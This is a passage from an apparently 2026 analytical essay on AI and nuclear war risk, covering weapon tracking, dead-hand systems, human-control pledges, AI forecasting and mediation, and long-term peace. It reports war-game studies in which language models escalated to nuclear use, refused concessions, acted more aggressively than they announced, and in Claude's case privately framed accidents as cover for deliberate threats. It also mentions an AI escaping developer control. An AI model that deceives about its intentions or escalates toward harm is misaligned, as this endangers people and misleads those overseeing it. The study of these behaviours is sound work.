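AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is less pessimistic about the technology than Slovic and Lin, and predicts that AI will not start a war any time soon. Slovic and Lin also expect a person to make the fatal decision, but the two sides disagree about how much of the danger to blame on the software that informs it.

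### If hidden weapons become easier to find

Deterrence depends on weapons that can survive an attack, and most of these survive by hiding or moving. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, argues that AI, combined with space sensors, drones, computer vision and hacked phones, can now track mobile targets that were once very hard to follow. He compares this to a car insurer's phone app, which uses location data and driving habits to work out how a customer drives after an hour in a pub, or whether a teenager is at the wheel. A missile crew's habits, such as the roads it uses and the fuel trucks that travel with it, could similarly help an enemy track it.

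Submarines are harder to find than missile launchers on roads because seawater blocks light and most radio waves, so navies listen for submarines instead. AI can pick fainter sounds out of the noise, but only if a sensor is close enough to record them.

The imaginary rivals Northland and Southland show how good the tracking would have to be. Suppose Southland's 60 surviving warheads are on four submarines, with 15 on each. If Northland has a 50 per cent chance of finding and sinking each submarine, it has only a 6 per cent chance of sinking all four at once. If the chance for each is 90 per cent, the chance of sinking all four is 66 per cent, which still leaves a one-in-three chance that at least 15 warheads will hit Northland's cities. A rational government would not attack at those odds unless it thought a war was coming anyway.

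Southland's government doesn't know how good Northland's tracking is. It may decide that it can no longer count on being able to retaliate after an attack, and so adopt launch on warning or give submarine captains authority to fire without orders. Fear of a successful first strike could lead Southland to do this even if Northland couldn't carry one out, and both countries would then face a greater risk of war by mistake.

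States can also respond in safer ways. They can build more submarines and launchers, move them more often, and hide them in tunnels or among decoys. They can keep submarines close to home, where their own ships and aircraft can drive off anything that follows, and feed misleading data to software that looks for patterns. Bracken himself observes that each improvement in military technology prompts a counter, so no advantage lasts long. But a lead can be dangerous even if it lasts only as long as one crisis. Countries with small arsenals and little money, such as North Korea and Pakistan, will also find it harder to keep up.

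In the 2024 survey, Williams and colleagues asked participants how their forecasts would change if ballistic-missile submarines became easier to detect. The median forecast did not change. This fits the arithmetic above, in which an attacker still risks retaliation even with very good tracking. The result is weaker evidence about land-based launchers, which the question did not cover. The median could also have stayed the same even if a minority of participants became much more worried.

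### Would automatic retaliation deter better?

A country whose nuclear arsenal is threatened can try to ensure retaliation even if its leaders are dead. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a system that the Soviet Union deployed for this purpose during the Cold War, called Perimeter or Dead Hand. The system monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official. A person still had to act, so the system was only partly automatic. Two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have argued that the United States needs its own dead hand.

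A system like this could make war by mistake less likely, because leaders who know that retaliation will follow their deaths have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. But that benefit depends on the system waiting for real nuclear explosions and on a sensible official making the final decision.

Schwartz and Horowitz are more worried that a government might automate its nuclear weapons to help it attack a neighbour. Nuclear threats are usually poor tools for conquest, partly because carrying one out against another nuclear power would be suicidal, and partly because there is a strong norm against using the weapons at all. A machine that will fire regardless makes the threat more believable, because the leader can no longer change their mind. Game theorists call this a commitment device. It solves for threats the same problem that makes peace agreements fragile, which is that each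 side may doubt the other will do what it said.

They surveyed British members of parliament and the public to find out whether people would believe such a threat. In the scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on NATO countries that come to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down when Russia had automated it.

The result shows that the temptation is real, but a government would find it harder to make such a threat credible in practice than in a survey. Its rival would have to believe that the machine exists and that nobody can turn it off, and would have reason to doubt the second claim because any sane leader would want a secret way to turn it off. The threat would also endanger the country making it. If the system wrongly concluded once every ten years, on average, that the enemy had crossed the line, leaving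 it on for a month would carry a 0.8 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war by accident. That is about three times the median expert's estimate of the risk of a catastrophe in a whole year.

### Looking for faults before they matter

A fail-safe review looks for weaknesses in nuclear forces and warning systems before they cause an alarm or a launch. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* defines it as a comprehensive, independent and regular check that nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use.

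In a fail-safe review, each state would examine how a fault, a misunderstanding or a disobedient officer could lead its own forces to launch, and the reviewers would recommend changes. A state can do this without showing its secrets to a rival or waiting for a treaty, which helps explain why fail-safe reviews were one of the two most popular policies in the 2024 survey. But a rival can't see whether the review was honest or whether anyone acted on it.

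AI makes these reviews harder. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that engineers can test them adequately, and that people's judgement is central to each decision, but none of these assumptions is safe for a large neural network. The reviews are also harder because commercial firms develop most of the technology. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that these firms' engineers generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear officials don't understand advanced AI.

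A useful review would therefore have to ask new questions, including whether two sensors that officers treat as independent now rely on the same model, whether the supplier has changed the model since the last test, and what officers do in an exercise when the software is set to give wrong answers. It would also have to cover intelligence analysis, cyber operations and conventional targeting, because these all affect what a leader believes in a crisis. The false report about the Chinese ship, for example, came from an ordinary analyst and did not involve nuclear command.

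### Promises to keep people in control

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House statement in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). Neither government seemed about to give AI that control, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

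Two years later, Presidents Trump and Xi seem to have gone further, but the terms are much less clear. After they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. He also gave a narrower version, that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Reuters quoted both statements in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first version would require a human to be involved when a drone chooses a single target, while the second might let the drone choose alone. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

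China and the US have made more practical progress on communication. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for incidents involving AI and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). With a channel like this, Washington could have asked Beijing about the Chinese ship's cargo before sending anyone to seize it.

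A pledge of human control rules out the least likely danger, a computer launching missiles on its own, but it would not prevent a president from ordering a launch because of a false report. The Arms Control Association calls the principle necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on what human control means or how to hold anyone to account. Neither agreement includes Russia. Compliance would also be very difficult to verify, because satellites can count silos but can't show whether a launch order needs a person's consent.

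The association proposes a formal commitment by the major nuclear powers and technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic blocks in command systems that would stop AI from taking steps towards nuclear escalation. It also wants these states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. This would do more than any improvement in software to make false alarms harmless, because a leader who intends to wait until a warhead has landed does not have to decide anything based on sensor data. But a government can risk waiting only if it is confident that enough of its weapons would survive, and better AI tracking could weaken that confidence.

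## Can AI tools help diplomats and leaders avoid war?

A government that doesn't have to launch on warning has time for diplomacy. AI could help it use that time by forecasting crises, finding terms both sides could accept, mediating between groups, or advising a leader on the next move. AI now forecasts ordinary events about as well as skilled people do, but there is no comparable evidence that it can help nuclear rivals negotiate.

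### Forecasting a crisis

The best forecasting programs do more than ask a chatbot for a forecast. One from the company Cassi AI breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several language models. Another model then examines their reasoning and produces a final probability.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs. In spring 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that they led by 0.26 points in summer 2026, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual program.

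ForecastBench, a test that compares AI with superforecasters, gives similar evidence. By July 2026 several programs were statistically level with the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Good Judgment, the superforecasters' firm, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. In its work for clients, the firm has found no AI that equals them, but it says the sample is small, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

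These results are little evidence of how well AI can forecast great-power war. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives two typical Metaculus questions, on how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares. ForecastBench does include questions about armed conflict, but conflict is usually easiest to predict where it is already happening. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) describes a model that uses only past patterns of violence. Over 36 months, it did almost as well as the best version of ViEWS, an early-warning system with hundreds more inputs. The great powers have not fought each other on a large scale since the Korean War, so such a model has no recent pattern of war between them to extend.

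A program can also learn which countries are violent without learning when violence will rise. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tested whether two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, could predict if deaths in a given country would rise more than 30 per cent above their recent level in the next 30 days. For seven countries that get little English-language news coverage, Llama predicted a rise every time. For four that get a lot, GPT-4o never predicted a rise, so it missed all five that occurred. A simple statistical model that used only recent violence, and not the country's name, did better overall. The newest programs are much better than these two models, but a foreign ministry should still check whether its program can tell a dangerous month from a quiet one in the same country.

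Leaders also need forecasts of how the chance of war would change if they sent warships or offered talks. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found it significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. Experts Alexander spoke to thought it was still worse than top superforecasters.

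Even a correct answer to an "if" question can mislead. In the earlier example, one year in 50 brings a crisis with a 10 per cent chance of war, and each other year has a 0.05 per cent chance. Suppose a government sends warships in every crisis year and in one of the 49 calm years. The chance of war is then about 5 per cent in years when it sends ships and 0.05 per cent in years when it doesn't. The ships appear to make war a hundred times more likely, even if they have no effect. Researchers can't rerun history to separate cause from correlation, so the institute is testing AI on a computer strategy game, where they can reload a saved position and change one thing.

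### Finding terms both sides could accept

Negotiators can often do better than meeting halfway on every issue. Suppose Northland and Southland disagree about missile limits and inspection rules. Northland values getting its way on missiles at 8 points and on inspections at 2, while Southland values them at 2 and 8. If they meet halfway on both, each gets 5 points. If Northland gets its way on missiles and Southland on inspections, each gets 8.

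Learning what each side cares about most is the hard part of a negotiation. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes an AI system that talks to a person before a negotiation, estimates their priorities and writes a report for a human to review. The typical error in its estimates was 36 per cent smaller than in human mediators' estimates. People's trust and confidence improved about as much as with a human mediator. But the estimates came from one scenario, and people rated their own trust and confidence soon afterwards.

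Governments have more reason to hide their priorities. If Northland learns how much Southland cares about inspections, it can pretend to care about them too and demand something extra for giving way. A program that both governments trusted could take their priorities in confidence and reveal only a proposed deal. But either government might lie to the program or suspect that the other had access to it. The same software could help one side alone by working out a rival's priorities from its speeches and messages.

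### Mediating between groups

In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, an experiment with an AI mediator. Groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on divisive political questions. The AI drafted a statement that each group might agree on, the members criticised it, and the AI revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together.

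Agreeing on a statement is much easier than settling a dispute, because a statement doesn't require anyone to give anything up. Hale and Gratch (2026) studied something closer to real bargaining in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, where people argued out a dispute with an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator. The AI was significantly better than the human mediators at reducing negative emotion, and it suggested more trade-offs. There was weaker evidence that it helped people reach better deals when both sides could gain.

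An experienced diplomat would be harder for an AI mediator to match than a novice. Diplomats also negotiate for governments that may reject the terms they agree on. Perry World House warns that polarised politics in Western nuclear powers, and strongman rule in authoritarian ones, could stop governments from negotiating treaties or carrying them out. A mediator that calms the negotiators has no influence over a parliament or ruler outside the talks. The technology may be more useful in unofficial talks between former officials, who can explore possible terms without committing their governments.

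### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

An AI adviser could suggest responses during a crisis and predict how a rival would react. Researchers have had language models play war games to look for signs of how such an adviser might behave.

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had AI models run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a game about a crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Both experiments used models that are now well out of date.

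In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated crises between two nuclear superpowers, using GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and random accidents sometimes made a move more aggressive than the model had chosen.

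At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. The table shows how often each model reached each level in its games.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

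Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because accidents made its already extreme moves worse. Rivals de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, gave much calmer results. It put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2. About half the scenarios were crises, in which the model advised a named country and chose one of five responses, from no escalation to nuclear use. Each model answered every version of a question five times. Each chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its crisis answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

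### What a simulation says about a real adviser

Some of the gap between these two results comes from the length of the games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon each turn would do so in 28 per cent of games that long. But GPT-5.2 did so in 64 per cent of games, so the design of the game must also matter. Payne's models played leaders rather than advisers, some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again, and every game had a winner. The 95 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike.

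A more informative result is how much the answers change with the circumstances. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time without a deadline and every time with one. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not explain the whole change. But real crises often have deadlines, such as when a ship is approaching a blockade, and a government that tested an AI adviser only on slow-moving crises could badly misjudge it.

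The models also give inconsistent answers. In Jensen and colleagues' test, all five answers to the same question about a crisis matched only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of these questions, some of a model's answers were nuclear options and others were non-nuclear. If a program recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an official who asks four times has a 59 per cent chance of getting that recommendation at least once. Someone who already wants to make a threat could keep asking until the program recommends it.

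The models' answers also varied with the country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. This difference is not necessarily a bias, because some countries do rely more on early nuclear threats. Jensen and colleagues had no answers from human experts to compare with, so their test can't show whether the models are too aggressive.

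The absence of concessions in Payne's games is more worrying, because concessions can end a crisis. In 1962 Khrushchev removed the missiles from Cuba after Kennedy promised not to invade and secretly agreed to take American missiles out of Turkey. An adviser that never suggested such a trade would be a bad one. But the format of the games may partly explain the absence. In a small follow-up to Jensen and colleagues' test, models could reject the listed options and propose their own. They did so in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, each time proposing conditional cooperation.

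War games also miss the more ordinary danger of factual errors. Even a cautious adviser can push a government towards war by getting the facts wrong, as in the false report about the Chinese ship.

For now, a language model is safer as a critic than as a source of recommendations. Officials could ask it for the strongest case against their plan, or for several ways a rival might interpret a move, and then check those ideas themselves. Payne thinks simulations could become a powerful way to study crises if researchers first establish where the models do and don't reason like people.

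### Keeping a line open

A hotline is a dedicated link that lets governments exchange messages quickly and know who sent them. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963 because messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. It carried text rather than speech, which gave each side time to translate and think.

The nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs, and a crisis can involve more than two of them. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has proposed a shared system called CATALINK that would link them all and keep working in a crisis. AI could translate messages quickly, but people would still have to check the translations because a mistranslated threat could be disastrous. As fake recordings become easier to make, governments could also use a secure line to ask a rival whether its leader really gave an order shown in a video.

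The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 is a step in this direction. They also announced regular talks on AI, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" only because President Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". China's version says "AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next meeting was due by November.

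Both announcements promised a channel for "incidents" but did not define the term in the same sentence. Before the summit, the two sides had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). That could cover a program that escapes its developer's control, but a government might not want to admit to such an escape while accusing its rival of stealing AI technology. The channel also requires regular contact, as the title of *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) suggests. Officials are more likely to use a channel in an emergency, and to believe what they hear on it, if they already use it routinely.

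A real leader could use a hotline to explain that an aggressive move was an accident, but the rival would still have to judge whether the explanation was true. At least one accident happened in 86 per cent of Payne's games, and the rival saw only the aggressive move. Suspicion of such an explanation would sometimes be justified, because in several games Claude's private reasoning described its own accident as possible cover for a deliberate nuclear threat.

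### When the two sides understand each other

The main objection to all these tools is that many wars come from conflicting interests rather than misunderstanding. Two governments may want the same territory and each know exactly what the other wants. Perry World House thinks the disputes most likely to lead to nuclear war, including those between NATO and Russia and between China and the United States, probably cannot be resolved for now.

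| Cause of war | What better information could do |
|---|---|
| A mistake about the facts, such as a false alarm | Remove it, if someone checks in time |
| A wrong estimate of a rival's strength or will to fight | Reduce it, though both sides have reasons to bluff |
| A commitment problem | Show whether a state is keeping a deal now, but not whether it will later |
| A goal that a leader thinks is worth a war | Show the likely cost, but not change the goal |

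Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shows both the value and the limits of information. American officials publicly and correctly warned that it was coming, but their warnings didn't prevent it. Russia seems to have expected a quick victory, though, so a more accurate forecast of Ukrainian resistance might have prevented the war if President Putin had believed it.

Accurate information can also make war more likely. A forecast that a rival will attack next month gives a government a reason to strike first, and a good estimate of a rival's weakness can make an attack look as if it would bring few losses.

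The tools can also help governments deceive each other. A program that predicts what a rival will believe can help choose a lie that the rival will accept. In Payne's games, the models did what they had announced only about 70 per cent of the time. Claude's moves usually matched its announcements when little was at stake, which built trust, but at higher levels of escalation most of its moves were more aggressive than announced. If governments expect rivals to use AI this way, they may stop believing honest messages too. They would then have to rely more on actions that are hard to fake, such as sending bombers back to distant bases.

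Even so, a war over real interests can turn nuclear through a misunderstanding. An AI mediator or a hotline is unlikely to settle who should rule Taiwan or Kashmir. But if fighting began over either, a quick, believable message that a missile had gone astray, or that an attack would stop at a certain line, could keep the war from growing.

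## Could peace last for centuries without a superintelligence?

AI tools may help governments check agreements, dismiss false alarms and explain themselves in a crisis, but people would still have to keep choosing restraint. The best argument that they could is that they would not need to eliminate the risk of nuclear catastrophe. An annual risk of about 0.02 per cent is low enough for a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one for 500 years. If the annual risk started at the median expert's estimate of 0.25 per cent and halved every 50 years, a catastrophe would probably never happen. Human institutions would therefore have to halve the risk about once every two generations, without losing earlier gains.

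### What one round of reform would achieve

Governments already have a list of policies that might achieve the first halving. In their 2024 survey, Williams and colleagues asked how much each of six policies would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by 2045, and how likely governments were to adopt each one if they had about three years to decide. The table gives the median answers.

| Policy | Cut in risk: experts | Cut in risk: superforecasters | Chance of adoption: experts | Chance of adoption: superforecasters |
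|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis network for all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Fail-safe reviews in all nuclear-armed states | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| AI risk assessment | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
| Ratification of the test-ban treaty | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
| End of the US president's sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
| Treaty against making more bomb material | 9% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
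| All six together | 50% | 42% | not asked | not asked |

The experts gave the crisis network a 15 per cent chance of being adopted and estimated that it would cut the risk by 25 per cent, so the prospect of the network lowers the expected risk by less than 4 per cent. Doubters pointed out that some states have not used the hotlines they already have, and that North Korea and Israel were unlikely to carry out fail-safe reviews. The experts gave the least likely of the six policies a 5 per cent chance of adoption, so the chance that all six will be adopted is at most 5 per cent.

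Even if governments adopted everything on the list, it would not be enough on the experts' figures. Halving the annual risk from 0.25 to 0.125 per cent would, by the formula for accumulated risk, leave a 46 per cent chance of a catastrophe within 500 years, compared with 71 per cent without the reforms. Getting the annual risk down to 0.02 per cent would take four halvings. The superforecasters' figures are much more encouraging. They start at 0.05 per cent a year, and a 42 per cent cut would leave a 13 or 14 per cent chance of a catastrophe over the same period.

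The reforms are still worth pursuing. The median expert thought that a charity with $500 million to spend could raise the chance of a crisis network from 15 to 25 per cent. The network would take about 0.85 percentage points off the risk by 2045, so the spending would reduce the risk by an expected 0.085 points. For a war that kills 10 million people, that would avert 8,500 expected deaths at a cost of just under $60,000 each. Based on the superforecasters' answers, the cost would be about $625,000 per death averted.

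Smaller groups of experts judged policies for particular rivalries. Twenty-five considered a successor to New START. They typically gave it a 20 per cent chance of happening and thought it would cut the risk by 20 per cent. Ten considered a regular high-level dialogue between the United States and China. They gave it a 45 per cent chance, the highest of any policy described here, and thought it would cut the risk by 25 per cent. The dialogue that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 covers only AI.

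### Enemies who stopped preparing for war

A change in how two countries see each other can keep lowering the risk of war, whereas a policy lowers it only once. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945. In 1951 they and four neighbours agreed to put their coal and steel industries, on which any war effort then depended, under a shared authority and court. Further agreements on trade, law and currency followed, and today neither army plans for war with the other.

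In *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, Wendt (2003) explains how this kind of peace can reinforce itself. Two states that stop fearing each other can spend less on weapons and leave a border lightly guarded. Each then has a reason to protect the arrangement, and even to defend the other against a third state, because a hostile neighbour would bring back the old danger. He also thinks the memory of the two world wars pushed Europeans towards integration.

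France and Germany integrated without an overlord forcing them to, but they had unusual help. The Allies had occupied and divided Germany, American troops stayed in the western part, and both countries feared the Soviet Union. Two other cases owe less to an outside power. Argentina and Brazil both secretly developed ways to enrich uranium. After they returned to civilian rule in the 1980s, their presidents visited each other's plants, and in 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency that still inspects both. Britain and the United States agreed to limit their warships on the Great Lakes in 1817, two years after fighting a war. They came close to war several more times that century but settled each dispute, and the agreement is still in force.

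Britain, France and the United States all have nuclear weapons, and none of them fears an attack by the others, even though a single British submarine could destroy several American cities. The risk of war between nuclear-armed states can therefore be very low if those states are friends.

Experts in the 2024 survey spread the risk fairly evenly over five rivalries. If each accounts for a fifth of an annual risk of 0.25 per cent, ending one would lower the risk to 0.2 per cent, and ending four would lower it to 0.05 per cent. Ending that many could take centuries, and new rivalries could form in the meantime. The three great powers lack most of what helped in the earlier cases. They have no common enemy, they have different systems of government, and the United States and China disagree about who should control Taiwan.

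Friendship between countries can also fail. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Washington and Moscow moved from rivalry to partial partnership in a few years, much faster than almost anyone expected, and then gradually became enemies again. In 1991 few Russians or Ukrainians would have believed that their countries would fight the deadliest war in Europe since 1945. People can also abandon a norm they have adopted, which is Craig's objection in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* to those who hope that nuclear war will one day seem as unacceptable as slavery.

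### A world without nuclear weapons

If governments can't rely on friendship, they could try to get rid of nuclear weapons. Most countries already live without them. Deudney (2024) observes in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* that many states could build a bomb with reasonable effort but have chosen not to, and that several have given up weapons or programmes they already had. A treaty banning nuclear weapons is in force, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it.

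Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida (2025) explain in a report for the Carnegie Endowment that Russia, North Korea, Pakistan, Israel and several American allies feel too threatened to give up nuclear deterrence, and that the United States thinks it may need nuclear weapons to defend itself and those allies. Nobody can force any of these states to disarm, and their leaders believe that disarming alone would end their careers. Ukraine's experience has made disarming look more dangerous. By 1996 it had given up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for promises that included Russian respect for its borders, a promise Russia later broke.

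Abolishing nuclear weapons would also require far stricter verification than a treaty that only limits them. Russia has about 5,420 warheads, so inspectors who accounted for 99 per cent of them would miss 54. That error would hardly matter today, but if every other state had disarmed, those 54 warheads would be the world's only nuclear arsenal.

Even if inspectors could find every warhead, states would still know how to build more, and a crisis would give them a reason to. Suppose Northland and Southland have disarmed, and each needs 90 days to build ten warheads. Northland starts building, inspectors notice after 30 days, and Southland starts at once. Northland will then have ten warheads for a month while Southland has none. Both governments can foresee this, so in a serious crisis each has a reason to start first. Vulnerable missile silos create the same danger, but over minutes rather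 than weeks.

That difference is the best argument for abolition. States would have time to send inspectors to check a false report of rearmament, and no officer could start a nuclear war by misreading a screen. Deudney describes the writer Jonathan Schell's view that deterrence would also survive in a "virtual" form, because every state would know that its rivals could rebuild. This works only if a month's lead isn't decisive, so each state would need factories that its rival could not destroy in that month. But states with such factories could also rearm more easily.

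Abolishing nuclear weapons would therefore almost eliminate the risk of a false alarm starting a war, but a long conventional war could still turn nuclear. The United States took about three years to build the first bombs during the Second World War, when nobody knew whether they would work. A great power could now do it much faster.

### The plan to hand the bomb to the United Nations

An international authority that controlled all nuclear technology could stop a race to rearm before it started. The United States proposed one in 1946, when it was the only country with the bomb. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) describes how the proposal changed. The first version, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer largely wrote, would have created an Atomic Development Authority to own every uranium and thorium mine in the world, oversee all nuclear research and production, and license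 peaceful uses. This version relied more on openness and cooperation than on punishment.

President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier and veteran presidential adviser, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added penalties for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would start destroying its bombs only once the system was running, whereas the Soviet Union proposed disarmament first and controls afterwards. When the UN's atomic energy commission voted on 31 December, ten members supported Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. According to the US Department of Energy, the Soviet Union's stated objection was that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then prevented the plan's adoption.

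Baruch's changes made the plan harder for Moscow to accept, and Oppenheimer called the result "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". But the gentler original would probably have failed too. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* introduces documents from Stalin's files showing that he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, but only within the Security Council, where he had a veto. In August 1945 he had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Andrei Gromyko, who represented the Soviet Union in the talks, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb.

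Craig argues that Washington was no more willing. After the discovery of Soviet atomic spies, Truman and his advisers would not risk giving up the bomb only to find that Moscow had secretly built one. The American military chiefs thought even a 99 per cent guarantee against cheating was too weak. Stalin expected that Americans would run any authority strong enough to enforce the rules.

Even if both had signed, the plan's main safeguard would not have lasted. It depended on uranium being rare enough for one authority to own all of it, but by the 1950s prospectors had found that uranium was much more common than expected. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear material but does not own it.

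Conditions in 1946 were about as favourable as they are ever likely to be. Only one country had nuclear weapons, it had few of them, and a terrible war had just ended. A similar plan today would need nine nuclear-armed states to agree.

### World government or ruin

Around 1950, many people thought the alternative to world government was destruction. In a 1950 essay, the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that by the end of the century, unless something unforeseeable happened, humanity would have died out, fallen back into barbarism or accepted a single world government. None of the three happened (UnHerd, 2021).

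Russell was wrong about how soon a nuclear war would come. A 90 per cent chance of nuclear war within 50 years requires an annual risk of about 4.5 per cent. At an annual risk of 1 per cent, the chance of avoiding one for 50 years is 61 per cent, and at 0.25 per cent it is 88 per cent. His failed prediction is good evidence against very high estimates of the risk, but weak evidence about whether deterrence can last for 500 years.

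Russell also overlooked arrangements between world government and anarchy, which Deudney thinks humanity needs. *Bounding Power* argues that people are unsafe both under anarchy, where nobody restrains states, and under hierarchy, where nobody restrains the ruler. Deudney proposes a union in which states bind one another through shared institutions, much as the American founders divided power so that no part of the government could dominate the rest. A world union would have no foreign enemies, so he thinks it could do without the powerful army and executive that make ordinary states dangerous to their own people.

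Craig doubts that such a union could stay so mild. Warheads are small and easy to hide, so the union would need to be able to search any country and overpower any state that rearmed, which would make it the kind of state Deudney wants to avoid. The United States is also the only liberal country strong enough to set it up, and Russia and China would reject it for the same reason Stalin rejected Baruch's plan. Craig concludes that only a world state with a monopoly on weapons of war could end the danger reliably and permanently. But the history he recounts suggests that no great power would join one it did not control.

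Permanence is a much stricter standard than this problem requires. An arrangement that left an annual risk of 0.02 per cent would fail Craig's test but still be safe enough for centuries. Parts of Deudney's programme could help even without a union. Arms control has mostly limited missiles and aircraft rather than warheads, and he thinks a ban on all ballistic missiles deserves more attention. Bombers take hours to cross an ocean, so leaders who received a warning would have time to check it. All three great powers would have to agree to a ban, though, and states that rely on missile submarines for retaliation would need a replacement.

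### Is a world state coming anyway?

Wendt, a political scientist, argues that a world state will eventually form whether or not anyone plans it, and he guessed in 2003 that it would take less than 100 years. Two forces drive his argument. People and nations want others to recognise them as equals with rights, and they will fight if they don't get this recognition. Meanwhile, weapons keep making the fighting more costly. He expects the world to pass through five stages:

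1. **A system of states,** which recognise no limits on what they may do to one another.
2. **A society of states,** which respect one another's right to exist but still fight limited wars.
3. **A world society,** in which states settle disputes without violence.
4. **Collective security,** in which all defend any member that is attacked.
5. **A world state,** which alone may use organised force.

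He thinks every stage before the last is unstable. In a peaceful world society, a revolution can bring an aggressive government to power, and other states don't have to help its victims. Under collective security they must help, but a member can still leave and rearm. People will keep demanding rights that somebody can enforce, because a right that depends on a neighbour's goodwill is not secure. He expects great powers to resist the longest, but to give in as destructive weapons spread to smaller states and groups.

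Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, replies that very little except death is beyond the power of human choice. Wendt allows for setbacks but holds that the world will always recover from them and move on. That makes his theory almost impossible to test, since any failure can count as temporary. Eventual recovery is also little comfort to anyone living through the transition. If the risk of a nuclear catastrophe is 0.25 per cent a year, the chance of one during his 100 years is 22 per cent.

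A world state could also break apart. Wendt accepts this, and thinks a despotic one would be unstable because its people would keep struggling for recognition. If such a state kept nuclear weapons to enforce its rule, a civil war could put them in the hands of both sides. Wendt's argument is more useful as an account of why peaceful arrangements fail than as a forecast.

### How long treaties and governments last

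The record of arms treaties between Washington and Moscow is not encouraging for anyone planning in centuries.

| Treaty | What it limited | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
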